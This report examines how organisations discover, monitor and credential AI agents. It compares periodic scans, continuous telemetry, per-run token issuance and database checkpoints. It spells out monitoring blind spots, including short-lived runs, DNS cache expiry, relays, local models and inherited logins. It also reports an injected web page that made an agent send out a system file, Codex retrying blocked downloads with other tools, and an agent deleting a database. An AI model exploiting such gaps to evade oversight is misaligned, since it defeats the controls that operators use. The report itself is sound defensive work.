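Code scanners look for agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, for MCP servers, or for libraries that connect a program to a model. They can identify the file, and the repository's history usually shows who wrote it. However, an ordinary chatbot may use the same library as an agent, and the code may never have run. Scanners miss scripts that stay on one person's laptop and agents that business users build without writing code.

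MCP configuration files give more detail about packaged agents. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a program that runs on a schedule on developers' machines and reads the configuration files of supported agents. The program reports which agents are installed, which MCP servers they can use, and the email address of each agent's subscription, which helps separate company accounts from personal ones. The files can also contain keys that should be secret. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025.

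A configured server shows what an agent could use, but the agent may never have called it. An optional GitGuardian setting can partly fill this gap by reconstructing earlier MCP calls from the transcripts that some agents save on disk. The reconstructed calls include the input to each tool and the folder where the agent was working. They can date from before the company began monitoring, if the transcripts still exist.

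Many agents read MCP settings from the project folder as well as the user's profile, but Canale and Soulis's detector reads only the profile. Checking both locations would still not find a home-made script that does not use MCP.

### Four agents, five sources

The table applies the five sources to four cases. The container is on a developer's laptop. The hosted agent runs entirely on an outside provider's servers, as GitHub's cloud coding agent does.

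| Source | Packaged product | Home-made script | Agent inside a container | Agent hosted by an outside provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's machine | Product, device and user, if the tool supports the product | A connection and perhaps a child process, while it runs | Usually just the container software, unless a sensor runs inside | Nothing from the agent itself |
| Network traffic | A connection to a known service | A connection to a model provider, unless it uses a relay or a local model | The same connection as outside a container | At most, the employee's connection to the provider |
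| Cloud platform's records | Nothing, if it runs on a laptop | Nothing, or an ordinary function or virtual machine if it runs in the cloud | Nothing | A full entry, but only if the tool can read that provider's records |
| Identity systems | Any OAuth grants it has received | A key, if the company issued it | The same grants or keys as outside a container | Any OAuth grants to company data, often the best trace |
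| Source code and MCP configuration | Its MCP servers, and sometimes past calls | The script, if someone saved it in a scanned repository | Settings files, if they are also in a scanned repository or folder | Usually nothing |

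## Can a scan catch a program that exists for minutes?

A periodic scan finds whatever is present on a machine at the time of the scan or has left traces there. If a program starts and ends between two scans, the next scan can detect it only from its traces. The chance of catching the program while it runs depends on how long it runs and how often the scan repeats.

### The arithmetic of a periodic scan

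Suppose a scan takes place every T minutes and a run lasts L minutes, with L shorter than T. The scan catches the run only if the run starts during the L minutes before a scan. If the run is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of this is L/T. A run that lasts at least as long as the interval always overlaps with a scan, so the general formula is:

chance of catching a run = min(1, L/T)

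If a company's agents make 5,000 three-minute runs a day and the company scans every machine once an hour, each run has a 3 in 60, or 5%, chance of being caught. The scans therefore catch about 250 runs a day and miss 4,750. The runs total 15,000 minutes and a day has 1,440, so about 10 runs are in progress at any moment. The scans would still catch about 250 if all the runs took place in eight working hours, because about 31 would be in progress at once but only eight scans would happen during those hours.

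To catch 95% of these runs, the company would have to scan each machine about every 3.2 minutes (the T at which 3/T = 0.95), or 456 times a day instead of 24.

The next table applies the formula to the run lengths that Anthropic and Jellyfish Research measured for Claude Code, and to a very short script.

| Run | Length | Chance under an hourly scan | Interval needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
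| Short script | 5 seconds | 0.14% | 5.3 seconds |
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 1.3% | 47 seconds |
| Median session | 1 minute | 1.7% | 63 seconds |
| 95th-percentile session | 8 minutes | 13% | 8.4 minutes |
| 99th-percentile session | 27 minutes | 45% | 28 minutes |

Containers are often just as short-lived. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* found that 60% of containers live for one minute or less, so an hourly check of running containers has at most a 1.7% chance of catching any given one of these.

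An average run length can be misleading. Suppose that 4,500 of the company's 5,000 runs last one minute and the other 500 last 21 minutes. The average is still three minutes, and an hourly scan still catches about 250 runs, but 175 of them are long. A team that studied only the runs it caught would conclude that the average run lasts 15 minutes. To catch 95% of all runs, the company would have to scan about every 64 seconds instead of every 3.2 minutes.

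Scans are much better at finding an agent that runs repeatedly than one that runs once. If an agent makes n runs of length L at random times, and scans happen at intervals of T, the chance of catching at least one run is 1 − (1 − L/T)ⁿ. With three-minute runs and an hourly scan, an agent that runs 20 times a day has a 64% chance of being caught on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. A script that someone runs once has a 5% chance. An hourly scan could give a company a fairly good list of its regular agents while missing 95% of their runs.

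This assumes random timing, which is often wrong for agents that start on a schedule. If an agent runs from 9:00 to 9:03 every morning and the scan runs at half past each hour, the scan will never catch it. A scan at one minute past each hour would catch it every day. A company can avoid this by randomizing scan times.

The formula also applies only to evidence that disappears when the run ends. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a periodic check that retrieves the activity records AI systems have sent to monitoring services since the last check. If a record comes from a system that isn't in the company's registry, the check adds an entry and flags it for an administrator to review. This can detect a run of any length, even long after it has ended. But it only works for agents that send such records, and a home-made script usually won't.

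### A detector tested on one laptop

Canale and Soulis ran the most detailed published test of a periodic scan for agents. Their program, Agent Detector, runs on Windows two minutes after each logon and then every hour. It takes a snapshot of processes, connections, installed software, configuration and traces of past activity, but doesn't read prompts or file contents. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice about company policy that they must acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything.

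The detector has a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. To find agents that are not products, it looks for a process that is connected to a model and has started a shell. Windows lists the process that owns each connection and the address at the other end, but not the name of the service. The detector therefore has two ways to identify the service:

- **Dedicated addresses:** Some providers, including Anthropic, publish address ranges that only their own service uses.
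- **The DNS cache:** Windows briefly stores the names that programs have looked up, together with their addresses. The detector checks whether the address belongs to an AI service in its catalogue.

The detector needs the DNS cache method to identify many providers because they use a content-delivery network, whose servers also carry unrelated websites. It treats a connection to one of these servers as weak evidence of an agent, and is confident enough to notify the user only if the process also has a shell.

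For the test, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most of them sent harmless commands to a persistent shell and contacted a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key, so no model answered. The test also included three AI components that were not agents, such as a script that calls a model but has no tools, and nine harmless workloads. Of the nine workloads, three behaved like agents in the test but connected to services without AI, and five were ordinary programming tasks. The last was a loop of git commands that had inherited a setting for an AI service but did not use it.

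Each program ran for about half a minute, and Agent Detector scanned three times during the last 24 seconds. The researchers ran this test five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors that checked the machine about once a second. One looked for the file names of known products. Another flagged any interpreter, such as Python or PowerShell, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third applied the same rule to every program.

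These are the results with ordinary user rights, where a detection counts if it occurred in at least three of the five repetitions:

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

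The top row had to be zero because none of the synthetic agents was a known product. Both behavioural rules missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser without a shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent that ran under a renamed copy of Node.js. Both rules flagged all three behavioural twins and an ordinary package installation.

Agent Detector's score of 12 out of 12 is less reliable than it looks. It found two of the agents in only three of the five repetitions, and with administrator rights it found 11. The table also omits three agents that the researchers used to test known weaknesses. One reached its model through an unlisted relay, one ran inside WSL 2, and one lasted only five seconds. The detector missed all three, so including them would make the score 12 out of 15.

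Canale and Soulis also changed the detector after seeing earlier test results. An early version flagged the git loop as an agent, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers use a content-delivery network. They fixed both problems and acknowledge that these five cases no longer show how the detector would perform on something new, which leaves eight agents and eight harmless workloads for that purpose.

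The results also call for caution because all the tests ran on the first author's laptop, and real agents don't usually keep a connection and a shell open all the time. Even with 12 out of 12 detected, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 74% and overlaps with the intervals for both behavioural rules. The researchers also counted a detection when the detector had only established that a program was communicating with a model. It found the browser-controlling agent this way but reported the script with no tools on the same evidence, so an analyst would still have to work out which one was an agent.

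The detector scanned within seconds of each agent's start, and an hourly scan would rarely run that soon. This is the most important limitation when estimating how often a scan would catch a short-lived agent.

### Short, intermittent and long-lived agents

Canale and Soulis tested the effect of timing separately. The five-second agent had already exited when the detector scanned, so the scan was bound to miss it. Even with administrator rights, the detector could find only Windows' record that Python had run.

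A second, intermittent agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call, and started a new shell for each command. In the main test, the detector found it in three of the five repetitions with ordinary rights and in none with administrator rights. The difference came from timing, not from the rights. The agent and the scans both followed regular schedules, so the result depended on whether the third scan started before or after the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the test.

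The researchers then ran this agent for about seven minutes and scanned at random intervals of 4 to 11 seconds. The detector reported the agent in 15 of 40 scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). The agent was running throughout, but it had a connection open during only 18 of the scans. L in the formula should therefore be the time during which the detector can recognise the agent, which may be much shorter than the run. If the company's 5,000 three-minute runs followed this pattern, an hourly scan would catch about 94 of them instead of 250.

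The total would be lower still if the provider used a content-delivery network, because the detector would need to find a connection and a shell at the same moment, which happened in 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, the hourly scan would catch about 25 of the 5,000 runs.

Scans can also fail to identify the service behind a long-lived connection. Canale and Soulis ran agents that each kept a single connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, all of which use content-delivery networks. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes, three times for each provider, for a total of 288 scans. Every agent stayed connected to the end, but the detector identified the service in 168 of the scans and never after 295 seconds.

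The cause is the DNS cache. The agent looks up the provider's name once, when it connects, and Windows deletes the entry within a few minutes. After that, the detector finds a connection to an address it can't identify. For OpenAI, whose entries last no more than 60 seconds, the detector identified the connection for 55 seconds in one repetition, 10 seconds in another and not at all in the third.

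An agent that works for an hour over one such connection may therefore be recognisable for less than five minutes, unless another program looks up the same name. An hourly scan would have at best about an 8% chance of recognising it, and under 2% if the provider is OpenAI. When the researchers had the agents close their connections after each call, so that every new connection required another lookup, the detector identified 25 of the 31 connections it had a chance to find. But a scan is also less likely to catch an agent while it is connected if it keeps closing its connection.

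Packaged products are much less affected, because they leave evidence even when they are not running. On the test laptop, Agent Detector correctly classified all nine tools on the researchers' checklist. Five were installed, three had been uninstalled but left folders behind, and one was absent. With administrator rights, it could also detect that Claude Desktop had last run 18 days earlier. A company that only wants to know whether employees use such products can probably rely on an hourly scan, although the scan won't show how many times they ran.

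Scanning more often is practical up to a point. A scan took 154 milliseconds and used about 0.4 seconds of processor time across several cores. An hourly scan uses less than 10 seconds of processor time a day, and a scan every 3.2 minutes would use about three minutes. Scans every 3.2 minutes would also run before many of the DNS entries expired, though not OpenAI's. But to catch 95% of five-second runs, the detector would need to scan every 5.3 seconds, which would use almost two hours of processor time a day on every laptop, so it would make more sense to record events as they happen.

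### Why watching more closely is not enough

Before choosing that option, a company has to decide what to look for in the recorded events. Canale and Soulis use behavioural twins to argue that more observation doesn't help if a detector relies on the wrong kind of evidence.

They divide what a detector can observe about a program p into two parts. Behaviour, β(p), includes the tree of processes and the number, timing and volume of connections. Identity, ι(p), includes anything that names a product or a service, such as a publisher's signature or a host name. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must then give the same answer for both:

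f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

The researchers rightly call this trivial, but it matters when deciding how often to scan. Suppose the company with 5,000 agent runs a day also has 5,000 package installations that last just as long and trigger the same rule. An hourly scan would flag about 250 of each. Continuous monitoring would flag all 10,000, and half of the alerts would still be false.

How much this matters depends on how closely ordinary software resembles an agent. The three twins were artificial, but the package installation was real, and on the test laptop the broader behavioural rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. But the two rules used very few of the available behavioural signals. Canale and Soulis didn't test finer ones, such as the rhythm of a streamed answer or the link between the end of an answer and the next command.

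The research on encrypted traffic suggests that such signals work better for some agents than for others. Zhang and colleagues' classifier was more likely to confuse general-purpose agents that exchange plain text, because their traffic has few distinctive features. A home-made script may well belong to that group.

Identity alone is not enough to distinguish an agent either, because a chat program and an agent can connect to the same service. Agent Detector therefore first checks whether a process is communicating with a model, then whether it has started a shell. The same two checks can also run on a continuous stream of events.

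### Recording events as they happen

Continuous telemetry is a stream of events that a machine records at the moment they occur. Sysmon, a monitoring component of Windows, is a good example because Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes exactly what it records. For the five-second script that escaped Agent Detector, a suitably configured Sysmon could record this sequence:

1. Python starts. The event includes the full command line, the parent process and a unique identifier for the new process.
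2. That process looks up the address of Anthropic's service.
3. It starts a command shell.
4. It exits, five seconds after it began.

An analyst can still find the events in the log after the script has gone. The lookup event also solves the problem of the expiring DNS cache, because it records both the name and the process that looked it up. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that searches for any process that looked up an AI service and then started a shell. They expect it to catch short-lived agents that a scan would miss, but they didn't evaluate it.

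The main drawback of continuous recording is the volume of data. Sysmon can record every network connection, but Microsoft leaves that event off by default because there are so many. A company also has to collect the events from each machine, store them and write rules to search them. Continuous recording also intrudes on employees' privacy. Even hourly findings gradually reveal when an employee works with an agent, as Canale and Soulis point out, and a continuous record is far more detailed.

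Continuous telemetry doesn't fully replace a scan. It covers only the period since the company switched it on, whereas a scan can find a product that someone installed months ago and hasn't used since. The Sysmon rule can also miss scripts that use an unlisted relay or a local model, scripts that never start a shell, and anything inside WSL 2.

Network monitoring can be continuous too. Microsoft's Global Secure Access service inspects internet traffic as it passes through and looks for agents. On laptops with its software installed, the service can link the traffic to a user, device and process, which a firewall log cannot do. It labels an agent as "shadow" if nobody has registered it with Entra Agent ID.

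### What the measurements cover

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many unregistered agents continuous telemetry finds. The available studies instead measure the overhead of following an agent that the monitor has already identified, and which security rules agents trigger.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitored Claude Code on a Linux server. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel when particular events occur. The system reads the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption, records the agent's processes and file activity, and matches the messages with the activity. For example, if a reply names a file and the agent opens that file within half a second, the system links the reply to that action.

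The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%. Without monitoring, those tasks took about 92, 128 and 23 seconds, so an hourly scan would have had less than a 4% chance of catching any given one. In another test, a hidden instruction in a web page made an agent send a system file to an outside server. The system recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed the merged events to a second model, which detected the attack. If every run produced 521 events, the company with 5,000 runs a day would collect about 2.6 million events a day from its agents alone.

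*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on processes that end quickly. Its system starts from a designated agent and marks everything that agent affects. A new process inherits the mark from its parent, a marked process passes the mark to any file it writes to, and the file passes it to any process that reads it. When a marked process exits, the system also links it to its parent, so the connection survives.

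In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a file and renamed it. A separate program, which the agent had not started, later read the file. Each of the system's two versions reconstructed the entire chain in all 30 repetitions, on two types of processor. A conventional tool that records what the agent's own software reports did not show the later steps. In a separate stress test, the monitoring increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

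The perfect score shows that the system works reliably on one prepared sequence, not that it can follow any agent. The system doesn't record network connections or some faster ways of reading and writing files. It may also mark too much, because any program that reads a marked file gets the mark, even if it reads the file for an unrelated reason. Most importantly for discovery, both systems follow only agents that someone has already pointed them to. They could show what a known three-minute run did, but another method would have to find the analyst's script first.

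The best evidence from real companies comes from a vendor. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) used a week of June 2026 data from its security software on customers' Windows machines to analyse activity that AI agents had started and that matched rules for detecting intruders. Rules about access to stored passwords and similar credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity, measured by the number of machines affected.

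Most of this activity was probably harmless. In one case, an add-on that Claude Code was using to control a browser decrypted the browser's stored credentials. The rule blocked the decryption because an intruder might do the same. Sophos has already adjusted another rule, more than five years old, because agents had begun to write commands in a style that used to suggest an attacker.

These data show that continuous monitoring can link actions to agents on ordinary company machines. They don't provide a detection rate, because Sophos doesn't say how many agents ran without triggering a rule. An agent that copies a customer list using ordinary commands might not appear in the data.

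### Knowing that a run happened

An hourly scan is inadequate if a company wants a record of individual runs that last a few minutes. Continuous telemetry is much better if it records an event that identifies the agent and the company keeps the logs. Identifying a registered agent or one with a known name may be straightforward, but identifying a home-made script depends on recognising the service it contacts.

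Even a product that monitors continuously may not keep a record of each run. According to Microsoft, Defender's inventory has a single entry for someone who uses Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer. An investigator who wanted to know which run deleted a file would have to search the underlying events.

The record is useful even if nobody reads it until the next day. The agent's definition and long-lived credentials usually outlast the run, so the company can still find the owner, revoke a key or stop a scheduled task before the agent runs again. But the company cannot undo a deletion or recover data already sent elsewhere.

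### Knowing in time to act

To interrupt a run, the company needs the alert before the run ends, and delays in processing logs can take up most of the run. Scheduled rules in Microsoft Sentinel, a service that collects and searches security logs, have a built-in delay of five minutes. Sentinel also has "near-real-time" rules, which run every minute with a two-minute delay, so their alerts should arrive two to three minutes after Sentinel receives the event.

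The table shows what this would mean for the company with 5,000 three-minute runs. The figures are best cases, calculated as if every run were recognisable from the start and events reached Sentinel immediately.

| Method | Runs recorded | Alerts before the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly scan, near-real-time rule | 250 | About 42 |
| Scan every 3.2 minutes, near-real-time rule | 4,750 | About 790 |
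| Continuous telemetry, ordinary rule | 5,000 | 0 |
| Continuous telemetry, near-real-time rule | 5,000 | 5,000, with 30 seconds left on average |

Thirty seconds is very little time for a person to read an alert, decide whether the activity is legitimate and stop it. If a run lasted 45 seconds, even the fastest of these alerts would arrive more than a minute after it ended. Some monitoring produces no alerts. Microsoft says Defender's discovery of local agents is for finding and investigating them, and doesn't include alerts.

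Even a scan that finds an agent before its run ends may be too late, since the agent may do the damage in its first few seconds. One of the Sophos cases shows how quickly agents can act. OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and the security software blocked it. One second later, Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes after that, it made several more attempts, and within three seconds of the last one it had switched to another tool. The software blocked each attempt.

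It could do so because it checked each command on the machine itself, without waiting for a central service to process the logs. It also didn't need to check whether Codex was an approved agent, because the rules applied to the download method, whoever used it. The installer came from Python's official website, so in this case the software blocked something harmless.

Defender has a separate runtime protection feature. According to Microsoft, it inspects the user's prompts, the agent's requests to use tools and the tools' results, and can block a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. This could stop even a five-second run, but only if the feature works with that agent. For an unknown script, the company would need a control on the action or on the system the script is trying to reach.

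## Can agents be made to register when they start?

A company can require each run to have a credential that only one service can issue. The issuer records the run before handing over the credential, so its log is also a list of runs. A five-second script leaves the same kind of entry as an hour-long session, and nobody has to recognise either one from its processes or network traffic. The list is complete only if agents can't get access any other way.

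### From launch to expiry

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, describes such an issuer in detail. Artis argues that a company should set an agent's permissions when its run starts, because nobody can predict which systems the agent will need, and permissions fixed in advance therefore have to be too broad.

Some registration still happens before an agent starts. In Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a person approves a registry entry that names the agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk level. The entry describes the agent definition, so the company needs only one, however often the agent runs.

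Suppose the retailer's supplier agent then starts a run to check one supplier's stock. Combining Artis's design with the one in Unmitigated Risk, the run would go roughly as follows:

1. An orchestrator, the program that starts agents and gives them tasks, launches the run and asks the issuer for read access to that supplier's stock.
2. The run sends the issuer evidence of which program it is and where it is running.
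3. The request also names the employee for whom the agent is acting and the session that led to the request.
4. The issuer checks that the application may grant this access, creates an identity for this run alone, logs it, and issues a token that covers only this task. The default lifetime in Artis's design is five minutes.
5. The agent presents the token with each request and proves that it holds a matching private key.
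6. The token expires, and the issuer never reuses the identity. If the task takes longer, the agent can renew the token a limited number of times, but never with wider permissions.

The check in the second step is called attestation. The evidence might be a summary of the machine's software signed by a security chip, or a statement from Kubernetes that it started the container. The hardware can't determine who the user is or what the agent is supposed to do, so those claims come from the orchestrator. Unmitigated Risk's solution is to include a cryptographic summary of the claims in the data that the hardware signs, so that nobody can change them later. The claims can still be false, for example if the orchestrator names the wrong employee.

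Attestation works best for software that the company builds and deploys in a standard way. The issuer learns almost nothing about the analyst's home-made script from proof that it runs on a genuine copy of Python. The issuer would have to recognise the script itself, which the analyst may change several times a day.

A genuine agent can still receive a malicious instruction after it starts. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes checking an agent's identity, including the signature of its current code and model, at every critical operation. This should reveal a change to the code or model during the run, but probably not an instruction hidden on a web page, because that changes neither.

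If the supplier agent starts a sub-agent, Artis's design adds a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what. Each step can only keep or narrow the permissions. An investigator could then follow these records back to the first request, even if every program involved had exited.

The log wouldn't show everything the agents did. Artis's issuer records its own operations, such as issuing and renewing tokens, but not prompts or model outputs. It also records when a token expires, which may be several minutes after the run ended. The retailer would still need the database's logs to find out what the supplier agent read.

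### Which parts already exist

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A program presents evidence about its environment and receives a short-lived identity document, so developers don't have to store a permanent secret in the application. Forkast describes SPIFFE and SPIRE as the most mature technology of this kind. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has given them "graduated" status, its highest level of maturity.

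SPIFFE establishes which program is making a request, but not what that program may do for a particular employee. OAuth can handle this through an extension called token exchange, which lets a program swap an employee's token for one with narrower permissions that names both the employee and the agent. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is also the main way MCP authorises agents.

| Building block | What it contributes | Status |
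|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | A short-lived identity for a program that has passed attestation | In production use |
| OAuth 2.0 with token exchange | Permission for an agent to act for a user | Published standards |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | A link between a token and a private key, so that the token is useless alone | Published standard |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Program identities that work across different systems | In development |
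| Transaction Tokens | Permissions that narrow as one agent delegates to another | In development |
| Vendors' agent directories | Records of agents and their owners | Okta's is on sale; CrowdStrike announced one in September 2026 |

The standards don't yet settle what an identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops both standards. Participants discussed how OAuth's client identifiers have blurred the difference between a program and a running instance of it. For agents, this is the difference between an agent's definition and a single run.

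Flanagan also warns that more precise identification could harm privacy. Services might use the identifiers to link an employee's activities across systems, including what the employee was trying to accomplish. A service can check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it, so the issuer could keep the employee's name in its own log and leave it out of the token. The service's log would then be less useful on its own.

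Vendors combine registration with discovery. Okta's product for agents, generally available since April 2026 according to Forkast, finds shadow agents, assigns them human owners and keeps a directory. CrowdStrike goes further by enrolling agents automatically. Its Falcon Guardian finds agents and identifies their owners and users. Its new Agentic Identity Provider adds the agents to a directory and gives each one a cryptographic identity. CrowdStrike says agents never receive standing credentials of their own, only tokens with the least access and shortest lifetime that each task requires. A separate CrowdStrike product decides whether to allow each action, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike gives AI agents an identity provider* (2026).

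Automatic enrolment is convenient, but if a sensor can't detect the analyst's script, the directory won't list it. An automatic entry also doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the agent. Columbus reports that all 18,000 agents at CrowdStrike's Fortune 500 customer showed up on the first day. Software could have enrolled them that quickly, but the customer could hardly have checked 18,000 purposes and owners. CrowdStrike says that only trusted, registered agents can receive access, so the customer still needs a sound way to decide which entries to trust.

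### What NIST has asked and done

In a NIST concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked whether identity data should be fixed or specific to a task, whether to tie identities to particular hardware, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict its actions. The project would cover agents inside organisations but not, at first, external agents from untrusted sources.

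The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the conference session outline *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, recommends in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) giving agents a permanent identity with permissions that last for one task or session. The Coalition for Secure AI would make the identity itself short-lived, and Artis would create a new identity for every run.

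An issuer can reconcile these proposals by giving each agent definition a permanent entry and linking each run's own entry to it. The permanent entry lets the company assign an owner, and the run entries let an investigator tell two runs apart. The retailer would have three permanent entries for its agents and 600 entries for the day's runs.

NIST has summarised the comments and has since opened an online resource hub. Its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system operating them. It also says many organisations don't realise that short-lived agents need short-lived credentials and permissions.

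In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. In October, Booth (2026) published a second post in the agent series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

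The demonstration is still at an early stage. NIST plans to draft a project description, then build and document an example system. For now, the standards in the concept paper are only candidates, and NIST has not tested a combination of them with agents. The US government also lacks a unified identity system for agents across its agencies, as the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

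### How long credentials outlast their runs

If a run takes two minutes and its token lasts 15, the token remains valid for 13 minutes after the agent has finished with it. During that time, it is useful only to someone who shouldn't have it. For a company with 10,000 such runs a day, the total is:

10,000 × 13 / 60 ≈ 2,167 hours of valid but unneeded credentials a day

On average, about 90 idle tokens would be valid at any moment, compared with about 14 runs in progress.

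Artis gives a much larger figure of 21,666 hours a day, based on 100 agents working at once and completing 1,000 two-minute cycles each. The multiplication is correct, but 1,000 consecutive two-minute cycles take more than 33 hours. Each agent could fit only 720 into a day, which would reduce the total to 15,600 hours. To reach Artis's figure, a company would need to run an average of about 139 agents at once.

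The next table shows how the total for 10,000 two-minute runs changes with the token's lifetime. The 30-minute lifetime comes from a sample policy in Unmitigated Risk's post. The last row assumes that the orchestrator reports each exit and the issuer then revokes the token. Artis says revocation should take effect in under 30 seconds.

| Token lifetime | Idle time per run | Idle hours a day |
|---|---|---|
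| 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 4,667 |
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2,167 |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 500 |
| Until 30 seconds after exit | 30 seconds | 83 |

Shorter token lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. A 94-minute Claude Code session, the 99.9th percentile in Jellyfish Research's data, would need at least 18 renewals if each token lasted five minutes.

The total is useful for choosing a token's lifetime, but not for deciding between tokens and permanent keys. If all 10,000 runs shared one permanent key, that key could add no more than 24 hours a day, far less than 2,167. But a thief could use the key until someone revoked it, with all the access that any of the agents had. A stolen 15-minute token would soon expire, and might cover only one task.

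The risk from an idle token also depends on whether it works without a private key. An intruder who copies an ordinary token from a log file can use it any time it sits idle. With DPoP or a similar method, the intruder would also need the key, so idle time matters much less unless the intruder controls the machine that holds the key.

### Agents that never ask

The main objection to registration at start is that many agents already have access. Suppose the analyst's script opens the customer database with the analyst's saved login and copies what it needs. The issuer never receives a request, so its log has no entry for the run and no sign that one is missing.

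Agents on laptops mostly inherit the employee's access, and NIST says running agents this way makes a central registry hard to maintain. A company could therefore have a complete record of its hosted agents but almost no record of the agents on its laptops.

One remedy is to separate the agent from the employee's account. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. If the sandbox contains none of the employee's logins, the agent has to obtain its own credential. Nvidia has released a platform that could help. It combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). But the company would also have to prevent agents from running outside the sandbox. If the analyst can still start Python normally, the script will have the analyst's access.

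Unmitigated Risk would have the orchestrator hold the employee's authorisation instead. The employee connects an account, such as GitHub, to the orchestrator. When the agent sends a request to change something on GitHub, the orchestrator checks the agent's identity and attaches the employee's authorisation. The agent never handles the authorisation, just as a web page doesn't need to handle the login cookie that a browser sends. The log then covers borrowed access, but only for agents that go through the orchestrator. Storing many employees' authorisations in one place also makes the orchestrator an attractive target for attackers.

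The company can also remove credentials that agents might pick up, such as unprotected keys in configuration files and logs. Replacing them with short-lived tokens requires changing every system that accepts the old credentials and disabling those credentials. Tying the new tokens to a private key would stop someone from using a copied token on another computer. This may do little against a script on the analyst's own laptop, because a program running under the analyst's account can often use that private key.

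Employees will also avoid registration if it takes much longer than copying a key. SpruceID complains that requiring a new OAuth connection and a person's approval for every agent interaction creates unnecessary overhead, and wants software to grant permissions for specific purposes instead. Frequent approval requests can also weaken security. NIST compares them to attacks that send someone login prompts until the person accepts one without thinking.

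The issuer must also be available whenever an agent starts. In a comment on Unmitigated Risk's post, Mark Novak warns that the service checking the evidence would probably need "six-nines" reliability, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year. At a company with 10,000 runs a day, spread evenly, an hour's outage would prevent about 417 from starting and interrupt longer runs that needed to renew their tokens. Engineers might keep an emergency key for outages, but any agent that used it would be missing from the log.

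Discovery can help find agents that never register. If a sensor on a laptop records a process that contacts a model and starts a shell, the company can look for a matching entry in the issuer's log. A missing entry doesn't prove that the process is an unregistered agent, but checking for missing entries gives an analyst a much shorter list to investigate.

For registration to be unavoidable, the database would have to refuse any agent without a credential from the issuer. That is difficult while it accepts the analyst's ordinary login, because a script using that login looks the same as the analyst. The company would have to require human users to do something a script on the same laptop couldn't, such as touch a physical security key, and to do it often enough that the script couldn't reuse their session.

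## How does a checkpoint in front of a database or service work?

A checkpoint is a control in front of an asset, such as a customer database, that allows, refuses or holds each session or request. It can stop a harmful request even if nobody knew the agent sending it existed. Delinea based its July 2026 argument for protecting assets first on this property. It advises companies to choose the systems that matter most, such as databases, financial systems and deployment pipelines, and to control every attempt by a person or an agent to reach them. Companies don't need to count their agents beforehand, because the checkpoint logs any agent that tries to reach a protected system, which produces what Delinea calls "an inventory of the agents that matter".

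Art Gilliland, Delinea's chief executive, made the same argument at the Black Hat security conference in August. SiliconANGLE's *Agent security in focus for Delinea* (2026) quotes him telling companies that trying to discover every agent is "wasting your time".

Delinea has an obvious interest in this argument, which it published on the day it launched a checkpoint product. Its main example is an unnamed communications company with 440 agents and 100 human users, where an agent inherited a full set of credentials and deleted a database. Nobody could tell afterwards whether a person or an agent had done it. A rule against deleting databases might have prevented the deletion, but a list of agents would not have. Delinea's other example, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is less convincing. By Delinea's account, the agent exploited an unknown vulnerability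 and raised its privileges, so it might have got past a checkpoint too.

### The reference monitor

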